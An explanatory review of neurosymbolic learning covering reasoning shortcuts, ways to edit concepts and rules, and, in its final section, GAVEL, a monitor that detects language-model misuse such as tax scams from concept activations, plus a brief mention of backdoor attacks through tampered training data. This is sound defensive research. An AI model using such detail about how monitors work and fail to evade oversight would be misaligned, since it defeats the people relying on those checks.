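Some shortcuts come from a symmetry in the rules. "Red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red light", so a network can swap the two concepts and still satisfy the rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) analyses such cases as constraint puzzles. In one example, a network has to read pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that its readings of the pictures of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must its readings of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one readings satisfy both constraints, because the digits within each pair can be swapped and so can the two pairs. If the picture of 1 is also labelled, two readings remain.

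One test for shortcuts is to swap two values in a valid reading and check whether the result is still valid. If it is, the constraints allow a shortcut. But constraints can still allow shortcuts when no swap works. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some rotations of three or more values preserve all the constraints even though no single swap does.

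They also prove that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program uses a logic solver to search for a second valid reading. If it finds one, a repair procedure adds constraints until only the intended reading is left. The theory focuses on one-to-one readings, but only 5 of the 26 shortcuts in the driving example are one-to-one. The program can also list other kinds.

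Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that the definition of symmetry in this analysis is flawed because it applies the same relabelling to every concept. This makes no sense if one concept's values are colours and another's are shapes. Padding all concepts to the same number of values forces the definition to fit, but on a benchmark of rendered objects, this left 90.91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained by symmetry. Xu's corrected definition, which gives each concept its own relabelling, left none unexplained.

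Even the corrected symmetries can't explain every shortcut. A yes/no concept can be relabelled only by swapping "present" and "absent". No swap of this kind turns the three stopping combinations into one another, so these symmetries account for none of the 26 driving shortcuts.

Xu also tested whether the theory predicts where trained models make mistakes. In ten runs per task on digit arithmetic, models made 94 concept errors that left the output correct. All of them occurred when the product of two digits was 0, where one zero makes the other digit irrelevant. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Most of the 94 errors may be ordinary misreadings that happened not to change the output, since independent reading errors at the models' own error rates would produce about 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed.

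### Output scores and concept scores

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* compares DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Its first test was digit addition, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. Depending on the method, between 82.9% and 100% of the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned a shortcut, but none had when the architecture kept the digits separate.

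The next tests kept the digits separate but left out most of the pairs. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contain only 16 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. This allows a network to exchange even and odd digits. For example, if it reads a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7, it still gets a sum of 12. Another task has only three pairs, labelled with their sum, their product or both. The table gives the F1 score for outputs, then for concepts, both out of 100:

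| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 16 pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums of 3 pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products of 3 pairs | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products of 3 pairs | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

A network guessing digits at random would be right about a tenth of the time, so concept scores near zero show that the networks had learned a consistent but wrong reading of the digits.

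#### Real driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a dataset of real dashcam images, each labelled with the possible actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and with 21 yes/no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The tests used DeepProbLog because it is the only one of the three methods that guarantees its outputs obey the safety rules. The entropy penalty in the table encourages the network to use all concept values equally often.

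| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, and entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Shortcuts don't explain all of the concept errors, since even networks trained on concept labels scored only about 60 on concepts. The drop from about 60 to 39.4 without those labels is better evidence of shortcuts. For some actions, the network trained without concept labels predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Someone who compared the networks only on actions would still prefer this one, because adding concept labels lowered the action score by about three points.

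Concept labels didn't help with left turns. In many images, the labels wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, so the networks learned to predict that they were absent.

### Remedies that add information

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they can be expensive. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Xu points out that one of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA follows from four of the others, but that still leaves more than a million combinations of the other 20.

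The tests on MNIST-EvenOdd also show that a remedy can fail alone and work in combination. The table gives the F1 scores for concepts:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
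| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Semantic loss benefited less from the combinations, probably because the version in these tests computed its outputs with an extra neural layer, which can compensate for wrong concepts.

#### Reconstruction

In reconstruction, a second network must rebuild the input from the predicted concepts and some extra variables for style, such as handwriting. If the first network gives two different digits the same value, the second lacks the information to draw the right one. Reconstruction therefore prevents a network from merging concepts but not from swapping them, which is why it didn't help with even and odd digits.

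Reconstruction should work better on a task that Takemura and Inoue describe. The digits are 0 to 4, and the training data contain only 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can fit these sums in two wrong ways, by reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2. Both give two different digits the same value, so reconstruction would exclude them. Reconstruction needs no extra labels, but the second network makes training slower and harder. Marconato and colleagues consider it impractical for real street scenes, where the network would first have to separate each pedestrian from the background.

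#### Several tasks at once

Training on sums and products together raised the concept scores to at least 98.3 in the digit experiment. But each extra task needs its own output labels, and some combinations of tasks still allow shortcuts. Suppose the training data contain only the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), labelled with their sum and with whether the first digit is larger. Marconato and colleagues show that a network can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 and still predict every label correctly.

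They recommend sums and products for these two pairs, and say that this leaves only the correct reading. But neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits, so the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. Adding the third label, whether the first digit is larger, settles the order.

An easier option is to add a rule, such as requiring in the driving example that "red light" and "green light" are never on together. The network can then no longer classify a pedestrian as a red light when the traffic light is green, provided that it recognises green lights and the data include images with both a pedestrian and a green light. This doesn't work for addition, because any extra constraint would change what addition means.

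#### One labelled example per concept

In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) used a single labelled picture of each concept, along with altered copies of it. Their network turns each picture into a vector and averages the vectors for each concept to get a *prototype*. The closer a new picture's vector is to a prototype, the higher that concept's probability.

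If the digits in two pictures add up to 10, nine pairs of digits are possible. The method weights the possible pairs by how well the pictures match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the pairs with the most weight. The labelled pictures thus provide information about which pair is correct, which the sum alone does not.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, accuracy on digits was 96%, compared with 27% for a method that searched the possible pairs without labelled examples. In another task, the networks were trained on 4 × 4 sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits and labelled only as valid or invalid. Consistently renaming the digits doesn't change whether a board is valid, so these labels can't determine which digit is which. One example per digit raised accuracy from 32% to 99%.

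Andolfi and Giunchiglia's earlier prototype method did about as well, which suggests that the labelled examples account for most of the gain. Galván-López and colleagues mainly simplified training, since their method doesn't need a new loss for every task and took up to 50% less time per pass through the data. Prototypes work best when all examples of a concept look alike, as handwritten digits mostly do. Marconato and colleagues say that neither prototypes nor full concept labels have removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

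### Remedies that report uncertainty

If the available labels can't settle what a concept means, the network's predictions can at least reflect that uncertainty. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, but the training data doesn't determine whether the network should label it "pedestrian only" or "red light only". The network should then give each combination a probability of 0.5. The car would still be certain to stop, and a user would see that the explanation is unreliable.

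Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't represent this prediction because they assume that the concepts are independent given the image. This *independence assumption* makes weighted model counting easier. But if "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of stopping is therefore only 0.75, and training penalises the network for it. The probability can reach 1 only if the network is certain of at least one concept, so training pushes the network towards confidence that the data don't justify. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that the assumption prevents most of these systems from representing their uncertainty about shortcuts.

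*BEARS* (2024) avoids the problem by using an ensemble, usually of 5 to 10 concept extractors. Each member still assumes independence, but the training loss rewards members for learning different concepts. One might label a pedestrian "red light only" while another labels it "pedestrian only". Averaging their predictions for whole combinations gives each label a probability of 0.5, and "neither" stays at zero. The members agree on concepts that the rule and data determine, so the average remains confident about those.

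BEARS shows which concepts are affected by shortcuts so that people can label those concepts first, but it does not remove the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing what to label this way improves concepts with fewer labels than using an ordinary predictor's uncertainty. The drawback is having to train several extractors.

Another approach trains a single network to represent a joint distribution over the concepts. In *NeSyDM*, by van Krieken and colleagues, all the concepts start out hidden and the network fills them in over several steps. Later steps can depend on values chosen earlier, so if the network has chosen "no red light", it can make "pedestrian" certain. Within each step, the network still treats the concepts as independent, so existing inference methods still work. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS both in how well its confidence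 reflects its accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data.

For shortcuts that come from known symmetries, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf found a method that needs less computation. They take an ordinary network's prediction, apply every relabelling that leaves the output unchanged, and average the results. If the network gives "red light only" a probability of 0.95 and "pedestrian only" 0.05, averaging over the swap gives each 0.5. On digit tasks, the resulting confidence was more accurate than that of an ensemble trained for diversity, and output accuracy stayed the same. The method is exact only if the symmetry holds in the data as well as in the rules. If the data already distinguish pedestrians from red lights, averaging discards correct information.

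### Learning the rule as well

A model that learns both its concepts and its rule can go wrong in even more ways. If the driving network can learn any rule over its two concepts, 216 combinations of a map and a rule lead to the correct decisions, compared with 27 maps when the rule is fixed. In one of these combinations, "red light" is on whenever the car should stop, and the learned rule is "stop ↔ red light".

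Some of the 216 combinations are harmless. If the network swaps the two concepts, or uses one to mean its opposite, it can adjust the rule to match. The intended solution has eight such versions, counting the original, and people can repair the other seven by renaming the concepts after training. Renaming can't repair a concept that merges red lights and pedestrians, because the network no longer distinguishes the two.

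Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call the harmful cases *joint reasoning shortcuts*. According to Marconato and colleagues, these shortcuts affect concept bottleneck models and rule learners such as the Memory Reasoner when the models are trained without concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues also extend the counting method to learned rules. Under assumptions similar to those for fixed rules, a count of zero again excludes mixed solutions.

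The remedies are weaker here, because concept labels can make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the model learns the correct rule. For example, a model might learn to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd from pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. It could read every digit correctly and still learn a rule that gives the wrong answer for an even digit followed by an odd one, since the training data include no such pairs.

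### Testing for shortcuts with rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues released *rsbench* in 2024 so that researchers could test for shortcuts systematically. Its tasks include digit arithmetic, logical patterns of coloured shapes, rendered three-dimensional objects, and two driving datasets, including BDD-OIA. In all of them, the true concepts determine the correct output, so when a model has good outputs but poor concepts, an incomplete set of concepts can't be the cause.

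The suite includes *countrss*, a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It writes each possible map as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted one. It then encodes the requirement that the outputs be correct as a logical formula and counts the grids that satisfy it. Exact counting is usually too slow, so the tool uses an approximate counter with statistical guarantees. The tool also assumes that the architecture keeps concepts separate, because the formula would otherwise be too large. A network without this separation could have shortcuts that the count misses.

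For trained models, rsbench measures *concept collapse*, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of true concept combinations and p is the number of different combinations the network predicts. A driving network that predicts "red light only" for every stopping situation uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians uses all four, so its collapse is 0 and the measure doesn't detect the swap. Comparing predictions with the true concepts for each combination reveals both faults but requires concept labels.

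Without such labels, researchers can train several networks and compare their concepts. If the concepts differ even though every network's outputs are perfect, at least one network has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are less conclusive, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

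## Changing behaviour by editing concepts and rules

Suppose the driving system goes through a red light because it failed to detect the signal. Its engineers can set "red light" to 1 for that image, which corrects one decision. They can edit the rule, which affects every image that meets the changed condition. Or they can retrain the network to obey a rule, which changes its weights and could affect any of its outputs. The first two are simplest in a system built around concepts and rules, while retraining also works on an ordinary network.

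### Correcting a concept for one input

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can replace a predicted concept with its true value, and the second stage recomputes the output. Koh and colleagues simulated this by using the concept labels in their data instead of an expert's answers. For knee X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, so one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

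For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, because someone looking at a wing can name its colour without being asked about each possible colour separately. Before any correction, the error was between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on the training method. It fell substantially only after they corrected several groups of concepts, which they chose at random. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the error on the same photographs fell to 0% when they corrected every concept. Part of this success comes from the majority-vote labels, which let a complete list of concepts identify the species.

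#### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so Shin and colleagues compared several ways to choose which concepts to correct. One starts with the most uncertain concept, whose score is closest to 0.5. Another starts with the concept whose correction would change the output most on average.

These methods can disagree. Suppose the driving system gives "red light" a probability of 0.95 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, so the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. "Pedestrian" is more uncertain, but correcting it would change the probability of stopping by only 0.025, to either 1 or 0.95. Correcting "red light" would raise the probability of stopping to 1 if there is a red light and lower it to 0.5 if there isn't. The expected change is 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.475, or about 0.048, so "red light" is the better concept to check. Shin and colleagues used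 a more elaborate measure of change based on the same idea.

On the bird images, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. On SkinCon, a set of medical images of skin conditions, choosing concepts by expected change worked best, though its advantage over random order was smaller. Choosing this way requires running the second stage about twice for every concept, which normally takes far less time than the expert's work. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images helps, because difficult images can then get more of them.

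#### When a correct value makes the output worse

Corrections can fail because of leakage. When Koh and colleagues trained one joint X-ray model with a low weight on concept errors (λ = 0.01), replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. On SkinCon, corrections increased the average error of every sequential and joint model, whichever concepts were corrected first. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list was too limited and that the scores carried extra information, which the corrections removed.

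In both studies, corrections generally worked best with independent training, in which the second stage learns from true concept values. But how much corrections help depends on more than training and concept accuracy. When Koh and colleagues replaced the second stage of their X-ray models with a linear layer, corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain, even though the models had been about equally accurate before correction.

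The effect of a correction also depends on the form of the concept scores. In the sequential and joint bird models, the second stage receives raw scores with no fixed maximum, so there is no set value for marking a concept as present. Koh and colleagues used a score higher than 95% of those in the training data. Passing probabilities to the second stage avoids this choice. It also made corrections to a joint model more effective, but raised the model's error before correction from 19.9% to 22.4%.

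Correcting a model's concepts can't make up for concepts it lacks. On SkinCon, the error was still about 29% with every concept corrected. Shin and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data by hiding half of the concepts that determined the output. Correcting all the remaining concepts left an error of about 13%, compared with 0% when no concepts were hidden.

Corrections can also be harmful in the bird experiments because researchers often set a concept to "absent" when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight. A black tern has black wings even if the photograph doesn't show them, and marking "black wings" as absent points to another species. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have made no difference, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

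The other practice is the majority vote. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but some have white ones. Because the model has learned that black terns have black underparts, correctly setting a particular tern's underparts to white can make it predict the wrong species. For these birds, the edit that helps is to set the underparts to black, even though that is false.

### Editing the rule

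Debot and colleagues let people add rules to their Memory Reasoner during training. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) edited rules after training instead. Their systems learn by trial and error a *policy*, which determines which action to take in each situation.

The policy is a small network with a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes. Each input xᵢ is close to 1 if a concept is true and close to −1 if it is false. An "and" or "or" node with weights wᵢ computes

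y = tanh(∑wᵢxᵢ + δ(max|wᵢ| − ∑|wᵢ|))

and counts as true if y is positive. The constant δ is 1 for "and" and −1 for "or". Suppose a node has two inputs, each with a weight of 6. The part multiplied by δ is 6 − 12 = −6. For "and", two true inputs give 12 − 6 = 6, which is true, while one true and one false input give 0 − 6 = −6, which is false. For "or", the constant is +6, so one true input is enough.

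During training, a further step in the final layer turns the nodes' results into probabilities for the possible actions. After training, Baugh and colleagues remove unnecessary connections and change each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. A weight of −6 means "not", and a weight of 0 leaves the input out. They prove that the resulting network and its logic program always give the same truth values. An engineer can therefore edit the program and turn it back into a network, which runs much faster than the program.

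They tested this in a simulated corridor with three doors. The agent sees a 3 × 3 grid of squares in front of it and can turn left, turn right, move forward or "toggle", which opens a door. In the original task, it has to walk to a goal at the end. In one variant, it must stop in front of the goal and toggle it, and in another, it must stand on the goal and toggle. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both variants. For the first variant, Baugh and colleagues edited a learned policy to read

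turn right ← a₅ ∧ a₈

forward ← a₂ ∧ ¬a₁

toggle ← a₃

toggle ← a₁ ∧ ¬a₃ ∧ a₁₂

The edited program completed the task in the fewest possible steps, and so did the network made from it, without retraining. An edited policy for the second variant did equally well.

These rules are short, but their symbols, a₁, a₂ and so on, have no descriptive names. They stand for concepts that a separate network, the encoder, learned during training. Before editing the rules, someone has to work out what each concept means. Baugh and colleagues did this by searching for a minimal set of grid observations that defines each one, which is manageable with nine squares but would be much harder with camera images. The proof covers only the rules, not the encoder. The edits worked partly because the variants changed what the agent had to do but not what it saw, so the encoder's concepts still applied.

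Not every trained policy can be edited in this way. Of 32 training runs in the corridor, six never learned the task, and 25 of the other 26 produced usable rules. In the remaining run, one action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Making these weights equal switched that action on when another was already on, so the rules selected both. The two-way translation also doesn't apply to rules that give probabilities for actions, such as those extracted for blackjack. In that game, conversion reduced the share of games won from 42.2% to 40.8%.

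### Retraining a network to obey a rule

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, start from a network without a concept layer. Their method combines concept activation vectors with Logic Tensor Networks in a loop:

1. The user trains a linear probe for a concept, such as stripes, on the activations of a late layer. The main example used 150 images with each concept and as many without.
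2. The probe's output, between 0 and 1, becomes the truth degree of a logical predicate such as stripe(x).
3. The user writes a formula that combines these predicates with the network's own outputs. Fuzzy logic gives the formula a truth degree for one image or for a whole collection.
4. If the answer reveals unwanted behaviour, the user writes a rule against it.
5. Further training adjusts the network to make the rule as true as possible. The user can then ask new questions and repeat the process.

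Their example used GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2015. The user asks whether every striped animal of the horse family counts as a zebra:

zebra(x) ← equid(x) ∧ stripe(x)

The truth degree was 0.98 across 3,000 images. A rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, so images without striped, horse-like animals raise the score regardless of how the network handles zebras.

The user then tries a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, and finds that the network classifies it as a zebra. To change this, the user adds probes for black-and-white and colourful objects, along with the rule

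¬zebra(x) ← equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬blackwhite(x)

Before retraining, the rule's truth degree was 0.09. After five iterations, it was 0.94, and the truth degree of "zebra" for the quagga was only 0.08.

Retraining could have satisfied the rule in an unwanted way, by making the network stop detecting stripes or horse-like animals. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez checked for this and found that the truth degree of "equid and stripe" for the quagga was still 0.97. They give no figure for "black and white", although wrongly detecting that concept in the quagga would also satisfy the rule. They also don't report how well the retrained network recognised ordinary zebras or the hundreds of other classes it had learned. The example shows that the loop can change a chosen decision quickly, but it provides little evidence about side effects.

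#### Satisfied rules and correct answers

*Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (Wagner, 2022) tests the loop on a family tree, where the correct answers are known. The network received 22 parent relations among 17 people and rules such as "a parent is an ancestor", and had to infer who was an ancestor of whom. After the first round, it satisfied its rules completely (a truth degree of 1), but only 42.6% of the ancestor relations it predicted were correct. Nearly all of its information was about who was a parent rather than who was not, so it classified most other pairs as parent and child too.

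Querying rules that the network had not yet trained on exposed the mistake. One of them, that if two people are the parents of a child, nobody else is, had a truth degree of only about 0.37. Over three more rounds, Wagner added this rule and others. The share of predicted ancestor relations that were correct rose to 84%, while the share of true relations that the network found fell from 100% to 93.3%. The loop therefore helped considerably, but mainly because a person thought of the right rules to query.

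In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (2024), Wagner and d'Avila Garcez expect the loop to reduce reasoning shortcuts by aligning the network's concepts with people's interpretations. Because shortcuts also satisfy the rules, the labelled images used to train each probe are a better safeguard than a high truth degree.

#### Fairness rules

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also applied the loop to fairness in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI* (2021). Wagner's thesis describes a test with simulated credit records for 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The simulation made creditworthiness independent of gender but added a reporting bias to the women's records. A network trained on these records treated the two groups differently. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, revealed this difference.

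Wagner then divided the men and women into five levels of creditworthiness and added a rule for each level:

default(x) ↔ default(y), for every woman x and man y at that level

After retraining, the measured disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. This was a favourable test, because the simulation supplied each customer's true creditworthiness, which a real lender doesn't know. Wagner acknowledges that an ideal measure of which people are similar may not be achievable in practice.

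For real data, the method therefore derives groups of similar people automatically. Wagner tested it on three standard datasets on income, credit risk and whether offenders commit further crimes. The protected attribute was gender in the first two and race in the third. The networks met two fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires groups defined by the protected attribute to receive positive predictions at the same rate. *Disparate impact* is the ratio of those rates, which by a common standard should be at least 0.8. The networks' accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than that of Padala and Gujar's neural network, which was also trained with fairness constraints.

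The trained model doesn't need a person's gender or race as input to make a prediction. But the fairness rules are soft constraints, so meeting the criteria on test data doesn't guarantee meeting them for a new population. The later paper *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* also uses Logic Tensor Networks, to try to make each decision the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. It reports better counterfactual fairness than three recent methods on three datasets.

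#### Feedback on an explanation

Users can also correct a model by marking which parts of its explanation are wrong. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces a dataset for this purpose, CLEVR-Hans, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. In the three-class version, every scene in the first class has a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images, so a model can do well in training by looking for a large grey cube, but in the test images the cube can be any colour.

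A heat map over the image can't reveal this mistake, because the cube's colour and its shape occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues instead used a network that first converts the image into a table of objects with their shapes, sizes, colours and materials. A second network predicts the class from the table. The explanation gives each entry an importance, so a user can see that "grey" mattered and mark it as irrelevant. Further training then penalises the model for relying on the marked entries.

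The table gives accuracy on validation images, which contain the same misleading patterns as the training images, and on test images, which don't.

| Model | Validation, 3 classes | Test, 3 classes | Validation, 7 classes | Test, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| With feedback on image regions | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Table of objects | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
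| With feedback on the table | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Feedback on image regions hardly helped with three classes, while feedback on the object table raised test accuracy by almost ten percentage points. The table alone didn't prevent the mistake, as the gap between 98.6% and 81.7% shows. Stammer and colleagues simulated users by supplying the true class rules as feedback, and real users would presumably give less complete feedback. They had also trained the object detector on similar scenes with full labels.

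Another experiment used a single general instruction, that grey should never matter. This raised test accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The size of this drop is uncertain because results varied considerably between runs, but an instruction that helps one class can clearly harm others.

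### What each kind of edit guarantees

Correcting a concept for one input affects only that input, so it can't damage other decisions. With a fixed rule, a person can tell in advance how the correction will change the output, but in a bottleneck model with a learned second stage, that stage may compute an output the person didn't expect.

Engineers can check how an edited rule will affect the symbols before they use the system. For example, replacing "stop if red light or pedestrian" with "stop if pedestrian" changes the decision for only one of the four combinations of concepts, a red light without a pedestrian. The effect on the road still depends on grounding, or how well the learned concepts match real lights and pedestrians, even with a layer that prevents rule violations. Retraining provides no such list of affected cases, so engineers have to test for side effects.

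Most of this work does not test whether edits survive further training. A correction applies only to the current image, so the network can repeat its mistake on the next one. Koh and colleagues left open how models might learn from corrections. Baugh and colleagues suggest training further from an edited policy, but they have not tried it. Further training could move the weights away from −6, 0 and 6, and their proof would then no longer apply.

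Further training cannot change an edited rule kept outside the trainable weights, but it can still change the concepts the rule uses. Suppose engineers give an ambulance the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian" but continue training its network on decisions made by ordinary cars. Those cars stop at red lights even when nobody is crossing. The network can match them only by switching on "pedestrian" at red lights, so training will push it to do so. The ambulance would then stop at red lights again, even though its rule had not changed.

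A network may also forget a rule it learned through retraining if later training leaves that rule out. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez warn that retraining commonly makes networks forget what they learned earlier. Their loop can keep old rules in the training objective, as Wagner did in the family-tree experiment, but someone then has to maintain the list of rules and check that they don't conflict.

Later training data may also be deliberately harmful. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, found that symbolic reasoning gives some protection against tampered training data on average, but how much depends on how strict the rules are and whether they forbid the output the attacker wants.

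## Rules over concepts inside language models

Rules are harder to write for a language model than for a driving system with two outputs, "stop" and "go", or a bird classifier with 200 species. A language model has tens of thousands of options for each token and may generate thousands of tokens, so nobody can write a rule that produces the right text for every conversation. Some researchers therefore apply rules to a simpler decision, such as whether to raise an alarm or how to label a review. Others use no rules and let concepts raise or lower the probability of individual tokens.

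Concepts are also harder to list and to locate in text. The driving example needs only two, but a conversation can be about anything, so no list of concepts is complete. A photograph gets one score for "pedestrian", but a threat may take up only one sentence of a long conversation, so a rule about threats has to specify how long that sentence should count.

### Rules that monitor a conversation

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor that applies rules to concepts in a language model's activations. They presented *GAVEL* at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It uses 23 concepts, which they call "cognitive elements". Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link, and three are tasks, such as creating content. Another six are kinds of behaviour, such as making a threat, and seven are topics, such as taxation. The method has five steps:

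1. For each concept, a language model writes a few hundred short example texts. "You will regret this unless you pay me" is an example for "threaten".
2. The model to be monitored receives each text with an instruction to think about the concept while revising it. The researchers record its activations as it writes the revision.
3. A small network learns to detect the concepts from these activations. It takes in the outputs of the attention heads in the middle and later layers and gives each concept its own probability at each token, so several concepts can be present at once.
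4. During a conversation, the monitor keeps a *presence vector* with one entry per concept. An entry is 1 if the concept's probability has passed a threshold at any token so far, and 0 otherwise.
5. The monitor checks a set of Boolean rules against the presence vector.

The rule for scams in which the model poses as a tax authority is

tax scam ← threaten ∧ taxation

Suppose the model mentions unpaid taxes in its second reply and threatens the user with arrest in its sixth. The concept "taxation" switches on first and stays on, and the rule fires when "threaten" also switches on. A question about a filing deadline switches on only "taxation", so the rule does not fire. When it does fire, a person can see which tokens triggered each concept.

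Feeding the example texts to the model without the instruction in the second step gave activations that were less closely tied to the concept. Detectors trained on attention outputs caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors trained on the activations of the layers between the attention steps.

A rule can also have a graded score, the geometric mean of its concepts' probabilities. If "threaten" has a probability of 0.9 and "taxation" 0.1, the score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Gödel logic would take the minimum, 0.1, so the geometric mean lowers the score less when one concept has a low probability.

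#### Detection on matched dialogues

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and three types of scam. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics, and GPT-5 checked them. For racist content, the harmless dialogues included questions about the history of ethnic groups. The researchers set aside 50 of the 150 misuse dialogues to choose thresholds.

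The table gives averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. AUC is the chance that a random misuse dialogue scores higher than a random harmless one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless dialogues let through.

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Classifier for whole misuse categories, on activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
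| Llama Guard 4, on text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, on text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The activation classifier is the most informative comparison because it also uses activations but has no separate concepts or rules. Its AUC is almost as high as GAVEL's, but it wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections, while GAVEL flagged 0% and 2%. This supports the claim that splitting misuse into concepts reduces false alarms. However, the classifier learned only from misuse dialogues. GAVEL's detector had no harmless dialogues to learn from either, but in practice a developer could train a classifier on both kinds, and that classifier would be a stronger competitor.

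When told what to look for, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on misuse that was plain from the text. GAVEL did better when the purpose was hidden. In one test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these cases by combining "build trust" with a healthcare topic, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do as the judge.

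The monitor adds little computation, increasing the time per token by less than 1% (0.21 milliseconds on top of 31.8). It also worked in other languages, although all the example texts were in English. It caught 86% of tax scams in English, 97% in Spanish and 98% in Mandarin.

#### False alarms in ordinary use

The false-positive rate was 0.008 on one collection of everyday conversations and 0.088 on another, UltraChat, which consists of conversations with an AI assistant. A rate of 0.088 is high for a monitor that runs all the time. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse and the monitor caught every case, it would still raise about 88 false alarms for each correct one.

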